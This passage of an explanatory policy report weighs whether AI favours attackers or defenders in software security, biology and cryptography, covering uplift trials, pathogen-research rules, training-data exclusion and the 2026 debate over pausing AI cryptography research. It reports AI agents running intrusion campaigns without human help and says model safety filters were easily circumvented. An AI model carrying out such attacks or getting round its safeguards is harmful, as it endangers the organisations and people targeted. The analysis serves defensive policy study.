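Prices for a given task have been falling. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into Zero Energy for 61% less than its predecessor. But an attacker might use a newer, more expensive model that finds what the cheaper one missed, which would raise the defender's costs again. This is a bigger problem for the custom code and settings that each organisation has to check for itself than for widely shared software, where one thorough search by Microsoft can protect everyone who installs the patches.

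The second development is the automation of entire attacks, from choosing a target to doing damage. In September 2025 CNAS described such abilities as "nascent". Since then AI agents have run most of the PaperCut campaign and worked through Zero Energy without human help, so this part of the forecast has largely come true. The third is that AI systems remain unreliable, which hurts defenders more than attackers, who have less to lose from failures and collateral damage. Chismon made nearly the same argument a year later, so better models had not solved the problem by then.

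As of December 2026, few organisations meet Lohn's conditions. Chismon does not think automated defence is ready to rely on, and the patching backlogs show that many defenders are not fixing vulnerabilities as fast as they are found. Large software makers are the most likely to change this within a few years, because they can test repairs automatically and reach millions of customers with one update.

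Organisations that lag could benefit too, but mostly through their suppliers. Murphy and Stone note that the big technology companies' spending on security already protects many of their customers. A small firm that moves its email and accounts to a well-run cloud service, and lets its computers update themselves, gets much of that protection without hiring anyone. A hospital that depends on custom software and old equipment cannot do this as easily. Better AI will keep making attacks on such organisations easier until someone pays to replace the equipment or take it offline.

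## Is biology different from software?

A software maker can protect millions of customers with one update, because copying a patch costs almost nothing, but someone has to make, ship and inject every dose of a vaccine. This is one reason attackers may have a larger and more lasting advantage in biology than in software. But biology has some defences that software lacks, including some that work against a disease nobody has identified yet.

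### The speed of the threat and of the remedy

Attacks on software are faster than epidemics. The PaperCut attacker broke into several organisations within seconds, while a virus usually takes days to pass from one person to the next. But PaperCut's customers could already install a patch, whereas nobody has a vaccine on the first day of a new epidemic. If infections doubled every three days, roughly the pace of COVID-19 in several countries in March 2020, one infection would double 33 times in 100 days, enough to exceed the world's population. A real outbreak would slow long before that, as people avoided each other or became immune, but most of the damage could still come before a remedy was available.

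COVID-19 vaccines arrived faster than any earlier vaccine against a new disease. The dates for Moderna's vaccine show which stages took the most time.

| Step | Date | Days since the genome was public |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese scientists publish the virus's genome | 11 January 2020 | 0 |
| Moderna and US government scientists settle the vaccine's design | 13 January 2020 | 2 |
| The first volunteer receives a dose | 16 March 2020 | 65 |
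| The final large trial begins | 27 July 2020 | 198 |
| US regulators authorise the vaccine | 18 December 2020 | 342 |

Designing the vaccine took two of the 342 days. Most of the rest was hard to shorten, because a trial of effectiveness has to wait until enough volunteers have caught the disease. Manufacturing and delivering it then took much longer. At the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose of any COVID-19 vaccine.

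Even updating an existing vaccine can be slow. US regulators authorised boosters adapted to the Omicron variant nine months after the World Health Organization named it, even though they did not require a new large trial. Part of the delay was because Omicron kept changing.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund for vaccine development, wants to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising a new threat. It plans to do the slow work in advance, by testing prototype vaccines against whole families of viruses and keeping factories ready. During a 2024 outbreak of Marburg virus in Rwanda, health workers began receiving an experimental vaccine nine days after the government declared the outbreak, because developers had already tested its safety in people. For viruses without such earlier work, 100 days is still a goal.

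Software makers can also redesign what they protect, by rewriting a faulty component or switching to a programming language that rules out a whole class of mistakes. Nobody can rewrite the human immune system, and a vaccine usually prepares it for only one pathogen or a few close relatives. Governments can keep people apart, much as a company takes a server offline, but the lockdowns of 2020 showed how disruptive that is. They can, however, redesign buildings so that fewer people infect each other indoors.

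Searching for weaknesses is also more dangerous in biology. Programmers can safely test exploits on a private copy of a program, but a scientist who makes a virus more dangerous in order to learn how to stop it has created something that could escape from the laboratory.

### Should only defensive technology spread freely?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that AI often favours attackers. They expect cures for engineered pathogens to lag behind the pathogens, and note that many viruses still have no cure. A pathogen also copies itself, so the damage grows while defenders work on a response.

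They make a similar argument about power grids and water systems, whose operators may leave flaws unpatched for years because the equipment can't stop running or its maker has gone out of business. But they consider frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, more resilient. Their argument therefore depends more on how quickly someone can repair a system than on whether it is biological.

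They conclude from this that dual-use technology should spread widely if it favours defence, but not if it favours attack and could cause a catastrophe. This rule doesn't cover technology that favours attackers but could not cause a catastrophe, such as a tool for writing better scam emails.

The rule is hard to apply to a general-purpose model, because the same model may help a company patch its software and help someone plan a biological attack. A developer could restrict only the dangerous biological skills, if it can separate them from the rest. Otherwise, the rule seems to require withholding the whole model and losing its benefits for software security. The rule also needs regular review, since better defences could move a technology from one category to the other.

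Garfinkel and Dafoe's model supports part of the argument. In it, equal growth in attackers' and defenders' effort eventually helps defenders only if they can cover every point of attack. Vaccines against individual pathogens probably can't do this, because an attacker can choose a pathogen that no vaccine covers. This puts vaccines in much the same position as the missile interceptors discussed earlier.

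The argument also assumes that AI would let small groups succeed. Hendrycks and colleagues use the example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that killed 13 people in 1995 when it attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas, a chemical weapon. The cult had also tried to make biological weapons, but failed despite having plenty of money and several trained scientists. Whether AI could have made up for what the cult lacked is partly an empirical question, and researchers have tried to answer it in several recent trials.

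### Defences that work against any pathogen

Self-replication makes pathogens dangerous, but it also gives defenders an opportunity, because an epidemic shrinks once each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Defences against a pathogen therefore do not have to be perfect, whereas in software one remaining flaw can be enough for an attacker. Suppose each infected person would normally infect 2.5 others. If cleaner air prevents 40% of those infections and masks prevent 35% of the remainder, each infected person infects 2.5 × 0.6 × 0.65 = 0.98 others, and the outbreak slowly dies out.

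Air cleaning works even when nobody knows which pathogen is present. Ventilation, filters and germicidal ultraviolet light remove or inactivate airborne germs. In a room with well-mixed air, the concentration of germs is inversely proportional to the removal rate, so raising that rate from the equivalent of two air changes an hour to six cuts the concentration by two thirds. The benefit is smaller for two people talking face to face, and the evidence from real buildings is weaker than that from test rooms. Air cleaning also does little against diseases that spread through food, water or insects.

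Protective equipment has similar advantages. An N95 respirator, a close-fitting mask, must stop at least 95% of the particles in its certification test, whatever those particles are. It protects less well if it fits badly or the wearer takes it off. Many hospitals ran short of respirators in 2020, and governments could prevent future shortages by stockpiling reusable ones.

Early detection gives officials more time to respond to an outbreak. Laboratories can sequence the genetic material in wastewater and look for anything that is increasing quickly, including viruses that nobody thought to test for. If infections double every three days, an outbreak detected three weeks earlier is 128 times smaller when it is found. This helps only if officials act on the warning, and a system sensitive enough to find a new virus early may also raise false alarms.

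These measures make fast vaccines far more useful. Suppose doctors recognise a new disease when 100 people have it, and a vaccine takes 100 days. If infections double every three days, the vaccine arrives after most people have been exposed. If these measures lengthen the doubling time to ten days, about 100,000 people will have caught the disease when the vaccine arrives, and it can still protect nearly everyone.

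Equipping buildings and filling stockpiles takes years, so governments have to start before they know whether an attack will come. Building owners also have a weak incentive to install filters, because they pay for them while much of the benefit goes to people the occupants would otherwise have infected elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues are therefore probably right about the balance today, but it could shift a great deal toward defence even if we get no better at identifying or curing particular diseases.

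### How much does AI help people do biology?

"Uplift" is how much better people do with AI than with the tools they already have. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. The participants then worked for eight weeks without human guidance on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus, using a harmless stand-in.

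In the AI group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. With only nine successes in total, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of when models refuse biological requests, notes that the high failure rate in both groups weakened the trial.

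Hong and colleagues then combined the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. But both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the AI users became less confident during the trial that the models were helping them.

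One explanation for the weak result is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain from experience and cannot easily learn from text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that bad advice was also to blame. With co-workers at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, they examined the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

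In one task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen the right materials, but only 12 of them (21%) succeeded. The new analysis found that only 29 had used materials and a method that could have worked, which raises the success rate at the practical step to as much as 41%. Some of the other 27 might have failed at that step even with the right materials and method. But Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could well find more uplift.

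AI already helps novices much more with work on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison, they also beat experts who had no AI.

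The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may make the novices look better by comparison. Participants also knew whether they had AI, and a few found some of the questions online. These problems are unlikely to explain a fourfold difference. The models alone often did better than the novices who used them, so people who learn to use the models well could gain more.

Smaller studies of novices and experts have mostly been inconclusive. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a trial by Anthropic with 30 experts that found no significant uplift, and two laboratory studies with eight and ten participants. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more recent trial that compared ten novices using the company's Beam model with ten using Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The trial was meant to test whether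 releasing Beam would add to the risk from models people can already use, but it was too small for a statistically significant answer and involved no laboratory work.

Experts may be a greater concern than novices, because they already have the practical skills. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that AI could help experts in neighbouring fields fill gaps in their knowledge. It also reports that AI agents outperformed the median human expert on three kinds of task, including the automation of laboratory work. This evidence doesn't measure how much an expert using AI would achieve in a real laboratory.

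Automation could eventually make practical skill less important. In November 2026 scientists in Shanghai described AutoDNA, a laboratory in which AI agents plan experiments and operate the equipment. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) points out that people still built the laboratory, supplied its materials and repaired some failures, and that it did not work with cells or animals. AutoDNA therefore doesn't show that a novice could do dangerous work. Still, *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns biosecurity professionals against relying on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. That seems sensible, since both large studies used models from 2025, and models have improved since.

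There is less evidence on how much AI speeds up countermeasures. If AI had designed Moderna's vaccine instantly, it would have saved two of the 342 days. AI could save more time by helping developers choose which prototypes to test before an outbreak, or by producing candidates that fail less often in trials. How much more is unknown, because no controlled comparison of vaccine development with and without AI appears to exist. AI can speed up the computer work on both sides, but defenders then need safe doses for billions of people, while an attacker needs only one batch that works.

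### Pauses and bans on dangerous experiments

The United States has twice restricted gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new properties, such as the ability to spread more easily. Scientists do this partly to learn which natural viruses might become dangerous and whether existing treatments would still work. The main argument for restricting it is the risk of an accident, though published results could also help an attacker.

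The first restriction followed safety lapses at government laboratories. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air between mammals. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* explains that agencies could exempt only work that was "urgently necessary" for public health or national security. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with reviews of individual projects, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

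The pause held up defensive work, including efforts to develop animals in which to test MERS vaccines and drugs. The journal Nature reported in 2017 that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, had at first stopped 21 projects but later let ten continue. This suggests that the original pause was too broad and that exemptions reduced the harm. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much the pause delayed vaccines or treatments. Its benefits are just as hard to measure, because there is no way to count any accidents it prevented.

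The second restriction began with an order by President Trump in May 2025. NIH responded by ending support for some foreign projects and suspending others. About half of the 40 suspended projects concerned tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese article on the new rules. Critics in the article object that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and that officials also stopped some antibody research not directly connected to a pathogen. In July 2025 the microbiologists' society ASM (2025) wrote to NIH on behalf of 40 organisations, saying the suspensions were hampering work on treatments and diagnostics.

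A permanent policy followed in July 2026. The United States Government (2026) now refuses to fund research that could seriously harm society and is likely to have any of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist vaccines or treatments, and recreating an extinct one. Earlier rules applied to listed pathogens or those that might cause a pandemic, but this policy covers all pathogens. An institution that violates it can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

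The policy states that it does not prohibit the development of medical countermeasures. But testing whether a virus could evade a new vaccine may require an experiment close to the prohibited kind. An independent board must review such borderline projects, normally within 90 days and within 30 in urgent cases. Most vaccine development would not need this review, but when it is needed, a 90-day review would use up nearly all of CEPI's 100-day target.

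The policy's effect will depend on how officials interpret it. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long supported stricter rules, thinks it could be too permissive or too restrictive, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. ASM expects the policy to impede the response to future outbreaks, CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports. The 2025 suspensions continue until agencies issue guidance and set up the new review system.

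In October 2026 NIH revived a network for studying emerging diseases but banned it from looking for new viruses in wildlife. Researchers said the ban conflicts with the network's purpose, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026). The ban could prevent infections among field workers, but it makes it harder to find a virus before it reaches people.

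Other funding cuts will make the effect of these rules hard to measure. West Hawaii Today's *HHS scraps studies of vaccines and treatments for future pandemics* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the government cancelled dozens of studies of vaccines and treatments on the grounds that the COVID-19 pandemic was over. Nine of the cancelled awards funded centres developing antiviral drugs against possible future pandemics. In August 2025 the health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. If American work on countermeasures slows, these cuts may be a larger cause than the gain-of-function rules.

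### Limits on biological data and models

The 2026 policy does not restrict purely computational research unless it involves a country or institution that the government considers a security concern. A government group will monitor AI in biology instead. Restrictions on AI models therefore come mostly from their developers. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

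These safeguards were easy to get around, at least at first. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting the information they needed. The laboratory trial used models with their safety filters switched off, so it provides no evidence on whether filters work. Filters can also block vaccine researchers, as they can honest security testers. Defender-first access, with fewer filters for vetted laboratories, could reduce this problem.

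Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by removing text on dual-use biology before training language models. The models lacked the dangerous knowledge but did as well on unrelated tasks as models trained on the full data. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge through further training on up to 300 million tokens (fragments of text). This is useful for open-weight models, whose users can remove a filter. However, the models could still use dangerous information included in a request, so the method would do less to stop an attacker who already has the right documents.

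The harm that restrictions do to defenders is easier to see with models trained on DNA rather than text. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation, excluded viruses that infect humans, animals and plants from the training data of Evo 2, an open-weight model it released in 2025. As intended, Evo 2 is poor at predicting how mutations affect those viruses' proteins, but scientists who design vaccines need such predictions. Other researchers have since restored some of this ability by training the model further on viral genomes. A skilled attacker could do the same, so the exclusion mainly holds back people without the expertise to retrain a model, including some who work on vaccines.

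## Does keeping research secret, or halting it, protect defenders?

Keeping research secret can hold back defenders as well as attackers, as can leaving viral genomes out of a model's training data. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the factors that determine whether publishing a finding does more to help people misuse it or to help others prevent that. The question became urgent for encryption in late 2026, when two AI companies found weaknesses in it and reportedly stopped looking for more. Secrecy or a halt protects defenders best when nobody else is likely to make the same discoveries soon.

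### When does publication help attackers more?

Shevlane and Dafoe first ask whether attackers would have the knowledge anyway, which they call counterfactual possession. Secrecy achieves little if attackers can make the discovery themselves or learn it from one another. But Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore the common argument that someone else will soon publish the same result. If every researcher reasoned that way, all of them would publish, so each should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

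Attackers must also come across the research and understand it before they can use it, and they may need money and further knowledge. Research on defence can help them too, since someone who knows how a detector works can learn to evade it.

Publication therefore most helps attackers in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use a finding but not to discover it themselves. AI probably lowers the skill needed for both. In the PaperCut campaign, agents turned a published patch into working attacks within four hours, so people can now use findings they once lacked the skill to apply. This makes publication more dangerous. But AI also lets more people discover things themselves, which makes secrecy less useful.

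Defenders gain from publication if they did not already know about the problem and can do something about it. Whether they can depends on how many more people would work on a solution, whether a good one exists and how easily it would spread. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from the key to a single door. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system, which owners around the world would have had to do by hand. Publishing research on uranium enrichment is even worse for defenders, because there is no adequate defence against a nuclear bomb and centrifuge designs do not help anyone build better shelters.

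The framework covers only security. Open science has other benefits, such as economic growth and outside scrutiny of laboratories, so publication could be worthwhile even if it helps attackers more than defenders.

### Why rules for software flaws may not suit AI

In 2019 OpenAI delayed the release of its language model GPT-2, calling this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics of the delay also drew on computer security. One of two master's students who rebuilt the model pointed out that researchers often delay publishing a software flaw by only about a month. A team at the University of Washington released Grover, a model that writes fake news, arguing that attackers could build their own and defenders needed one to study.

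Shevlane and Dafoe reply that these arguments rely on conditions that hold for software flaws but may not hold elsewhere. Programmers can often write a patch in weeks, the patch usually removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates can deliver it. Attackers are also fairly likely to find a software flaw themselves, since that is normally easier than making a scientific discovery.

Misuse of AI often exploits social habits, which are harder to change than software because nobody can issue a patch for them. In one case, criminals used an artificial voice to impersonate a company's chief executive on the telephone. They succeeded because people recognise each other by voice. Software could perhaps detect artificial voices, but a company might have to monitor its calls and tolerate false alarms. Attackers can also adapt to detectors. When the Grover team removed the fake articles that its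 detector caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their warning applies most clearly to AI that imitates people. If an AI model finds an ordinary software flaw, the usual rules for publishing it still make sense, because programmers can fix it as they would any other. A weakness in encryption falls between these cases, because a complete technical fix may exist but a great many organisations have to install it.

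### How long should a secret last?

Researchers who find a software flaw usually give its maker a fixed time to repair it before they publish. Arora, Telang and Xu (2008), in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, show why a finite deadline can work better than either immediate publication or secrecy. The maker pays for the patch but bears only part of the harm customers suffer while they wait for it, so it tends to release the patch later than would be best for society as a whole. The threat of publication makes delay more expensive for the maker. Immediate publication puts more pressure on the maker, but leaves customers exposed while the patch is being written.

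As a simplified example, suppose a patch costs $3.6 million divided by the number of days the maker takes to produce it. While the flaw is secret, the few attackers who find it on their own do $1,000 of harm a day. Once it is public, attackers do $20,000 of harm a day until the patch is out. The maker bears a quarter of the harm and chooses the patching time that costs it the least overall.

| Policy | Days until the patch | Cost of the patch | Harm from attacks | Total |
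|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy without a deadline | 120 | $30,000 | $120,000 | $150,000 |
| Publication after 60 days | 60 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
| Immediate publication | 27 | $134,000 | $537,000 | $671,000 |

Some evidence suggests that makers respond to this pressure. In a later study, Arora and other co-authors found that publication made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

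The best deadline depends on how easily attackers can find the flaw on their own. If they did $4,000 of harm a day while the flaw was secret, the best deadline in the example would be 30 days. If nobody else could find the flaw, secrecy would do no harm and a deadline would only add to the maker's costs.

The example also assumes that customers install the patch immediately. With encryption, installing the fix is the hardest part, because thousands of organisations have to replace the vulnerable methods and a threat to publish puts no pressure on most of them individually. If researchers published an attack after 60 days, nearly everyone would still be exposed. A deadline for encryption has to be much longer, or apply to the users. The US standards body NIST plans a faster timetable for users to retire older methods.

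### What Anthropic and OpenAI found

RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography protect most web traffic, online banking and card payments. Both rely on mathematical problems that ordinary computers are thought to be unable to solve in a reasonable time. A large quantum computer could solve them, so NIST has approved replacements, known as post-quantum cryptography, that should withstand one.

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had each discovered flaws in certain cryptographic methods that internet security relies on. These flaws come from the mathematics behind the methods, so they were there from the start. The companies say the flaws do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and pose no immediate threat to the public. They promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it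 closely on what to disclose and when. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries.

The US government had already confirmed part of this on 2 December, when the NSA and two other government bodies issued a statement describing disclosures by American AI companies that affect the security of some cryptography now in use. The statement did not consider the disclosures an "immediate and widespread threat". VandeHei adds that the companies have not cracked encryption but believe they plausibly could with enough computing power.

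Neither statement names the affected methods, so outsiders have had to guess. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects several of their conclusions. After being briefed on the findings, Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves are affected. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda studied which methods the NSA wants removed and inferred that the discovery may be an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Schneier heard from a source he considers reliable that P-256, a widely used curve of this kind, was "broken".

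Cryptographers call a method broken if it can be defeated with much less work than its designers intended, even if the attack is still impractical. Defeating P-256 should take about 2^128 steps. An attack that took 2^100 steps would count as a break, but a machine that performed a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years to carry it out. The attack would be worrying mainly because later improvements might reduce the work further.

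The NSA's advice is weak evidence that RSA is in less danger than elliptic curves. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the agency suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that cannot yet move to post-quantum methods. It would be unlikely to suggest this if it expected RSA to fail soon. The evidence is weak because the agency notes no break in the methods it wants removed, and it had never approved them for its most sensitive systems.

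Many people confused the withheld findings with research that Anthropic published on 30 November. That research concerned lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, which are the basis of the main post-quantum standards. Anthropic first shared the results with the government and a group of respected cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group. Knodel (2026) reports in *How to Respond* that the group concluded Anthropic's attack would take more computation than known attacks. Anthropic saw no practical consequences for today's systems, but wrote that the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices".

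Knodel criticises the breathless speculation before the lattice results appeared, and argues that responsible communication sometimes means waiting. Even the announcement of the review group, meant to give calm advice, fuelled rumours. But once Anthropic published the results, outside experts could check them and explain why they were not an emergency, which they cannot do for the findings that the companies are withholding.

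### Who paused, and at whose request?

The companies' statement does not mention a pause, and accounts of one come mostly from unnamed people. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises The New York Times's reporting, and The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* carries a longer Reuters report. The main accounts differ on who stopped and whether the government asked them to.

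| Date in 2026 | Source | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 30 November | The Information | OpenAI had recently paused |
| 3 December | The New York Times | The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause, and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI | No mention of a pause or a request |
| 6 December | Axios | The Trump administration asked the laboratories to pause, but it is unclear whether all did |
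| 6 December | Reuters | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all paused at the NSA's request |
| 8 December | NSA | The agency disputed reports that it had asked for a pause |

Reuters's two sources, both familiar with the matter, dated Google's near-standstill to November, but only one dated Anthropic's pause to October. Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, notes that nobody had reported Google's pause before. Anthropic's publication in late November is consistent with an October pause, since the company could have finished the research earlier.

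The NSA's denial, which Barrett reported, is harder to reconcile with the other accounts. The agency may never have asked for a pause, or it may not count a request to move the work to a small team as a pause. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not confirm a pause either, but said in a podcast that the government was right to decide how this research is done and "who sees what when". At least some of the work probably stopped after discussions with the government. It is unclear how much stopped and whether the companies had a choice.

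According to Reuters, the NSA is considering whether to require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limit customers' ability to use commercial models to find weaknesses, and demand to see significant code-breaking results first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. A clearance requirement would be the strictest US restriction on cryptographic technology since the 1990s, when the government tried and failed to control the use and export of strong encryption. *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that large companies and independent experts think such controls would hurt national security.

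### Why a delay protects some things more than others

The post-quantum standards already offer a remedy for the withheld weaknesses because they rely on different mathematics, but replacing the old methods takes years. Matishak and Martin report that an executive order of June 2026 gives US agencies until 2030 to protect their most important systems with post-quantum encryption, until 2031 to do the same for digital signatures, and until 2035 to finish. The order also calls for a pilot project that should end by 31 December 2027, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to move their own systems several years from now, but are now aiming for the first half of 2027.

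Attackers can record encrypted messages now, before the migration ends, and read them once they have a method. The NSA says adversaries are already doing this. The White House executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* warns of the same risk from future quantum computers.

Suppose a hospital finishes its migration at the end of 2030 and its messages must stay private for ten years. An attacker has recorded all of them and, at the start of 2028, learns how to decrypt them. Messages sent since the start of 2018 are still sensitive then, and the hospital keeps sending vulnerable ones until the end of 2030, so the attacker can read 13 years of sensitive messages. If secrecy or a halt delays the attacker by a year, the total falls only to 12 years.

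A delay does more to protect digital signatures, which computers use to check that a software update or a website is genuine. A forger can exploit a weak signature method only while computers still accept it. In the same example, the attacker could forge the hospital's signatures for three years, and a one-year delay would cut this to two.

Finishing the migration a year earlier would have the same effect in both cases. A warning that speeds up migration by two years therefore helps defenders more than a halt that delays attackers by one. The December announcements seem to have sped up migration. Google and Mozilla brought forward their plans, and *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that eight large technology companies urged others to migrate as soon as possible. It is unknown whether slower organisations, which most need the time, will follow.

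### The case for secrecy or a halt

A programmer usually needs the details of a software flaw to repair it, but an organisation that uses elliptic curves only needs to know that it should replace them, not how an attack on them works. Publishing the attack method now would therefore help attackers much more than defenders, which is a strong argument for keeping such methods secret.

Keeping research secret has protected defenders before. When IBM's designers developed the American encryption standard DES in the 1970s, they knew about a powerful code-breaking technique called differential cryptanalysis. They strengthened DES against it but kept the technique secret at the NSA's request. Users were protected for more than a decade before academic researchers published the technique around 1990. However, IBM could build in the defence from the start, so nobody had to migrate.

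A halt protects against theft better than secrecy does because, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused*, nobody can steal a solution that no one has worked out. According to VandeHei, US intelligence officials fear that China could steal the laboratories' work and use it to crack encryption. Mowshowitz estimates that a halt at the top three companies would give defenders between a few months and a year or two. Even one year would be valuable if organisations used it to protect their most important systems first. A halt in this one field also sacrifices much less than a general slowdown of AI.

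However, a thief could steal the model instead of its results and have it do the research. Since the companies continue to improve their models, a stolen one might find the weaknesses faster than the original model did. If research stops while models improve, many discoveries could follow quickly once someone resumes it. Mowshowitz calls this accumulated potential an overhang. A halt in cryptography research therefore gives defenders less time than it seems to, unless the companies also protect their models well. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have tightened security around their most capable models.

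### The case for continuing the research

Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepts that researchers should disclose dangerous discoveries carefully and give defenders time to respond. But Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner and a founder of modern cryptography, distinguishes this from slowing the research itself. People trust a cryptographic method because experts have failed for years to break it. Without new attempts, a method may look secure only because nobody has looked hard enough. Goldwasser also thinks it unrealistic to expect mathematical discoveries to stay within one country or a few AI companies. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but many cryptographers with no commercial interest in the field would accept the argument about testing.

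The argument against a halt is especially strong for the post-quantum standards. If organisations spend years moving to methods based on structured lattices and someone then breaks those methods, they will have to migrate again. More research like Anthropic's work on lattices could reveal a serious weakness while it is still fairly easy to choose a different replacement. A halt would stop this research unless it covered only the older methods.

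Altman points out that such a line would be hard to draw. Designers of new algorithms have to look for attacks on them, and many of those attacks might also work on older algorithms. The NSA could address this by letting a small team test the new algorithms, as the arrangement The New York Times described might allow. But outside cryptographers could then check only what the team chose to release.

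Secrecy about findings also has drawbacks for defenders. Soghoian observes that the experts who know the details have had to keep quiet, while the public has had to work from hints. NIST's only statement does not name the affected methods, and when it expresses confidence in the post-quantum standards, it appears to be referring to Anthropic's published research rather than the withheld findings. Soghoian worries that panic will lead to a rushed migration, which would cost more than a planned one and could cause outages. Naming the affected methods would help organisations decide what to replace first. It would also show attackers where to look, but they may already be able to infer much of this from the NSA's list of methods to remove.

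Soghoian raises a further objection to relying on the NSA, which both protects American codes and breaks foreign ones. If the agency knew about the weaknesses for years and kept them secret to exploit them, organisations lost time they could have used to migrate in an orderly way. Only people with access to classified information know whether this happened. Under the proposed rule that the NSA get a first look at discoveries, the agency might sometimes prefer to exploit one rather than warn people about it. The US government has a process for weighing such decisions, but Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption.

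### How likely is independent discovery?

Supporters of secrecy or a halt must assume that attackers outside the participating companies are unlikely to make the same discoveries before most important systems have migrated. Opponents of a halt must assume that outsiders could make those discoveries soon, and that continued research would help defenders prepare faster.

An example with invented numbers shows how these assumptions interact. Suppose that migration takes four years if the laboratories halt their research, but two if they continue, because defenders learn from each new finding what to replace first. Ordinary research adds a 15% chance each year that an attacker steals the results, while research by a small, well-guarded team adds 5%. The table gives the chance that an attacker has a working method before the migration ends.

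| Attackers' chance of discovering it themselves, per year | Halt | Ordinary research | Small guarded team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19% | 35% | 19% |
| 15% | 48% | 48% | 35% |
| 50% | 94% | 82% | 77% |

A halt is much safer than ordinary research when independent discovery is unlikely, but otherwise it mostly prolongs the period in which attackers can find the weaknesses first. The small team does at least as well as a halt in every row of the table, which is the best argument for the arrangement the NSA reportedly wanted.

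These results depend heavily on how much continued research speeds up migration. If research cut migration time only from four years to three and a half, a halt would be safer than ordinary research unless attackers had more than a 68% chance each year of making the discovery themselves. This smaller speed-up may be closer to reality, because the warning of December 2026 has already given organisations a reason to hurry, and further findings might add little. Opponents of a halt therefore need to show that independent discovery is likely and give a reason to think that more research would change what defenders do.

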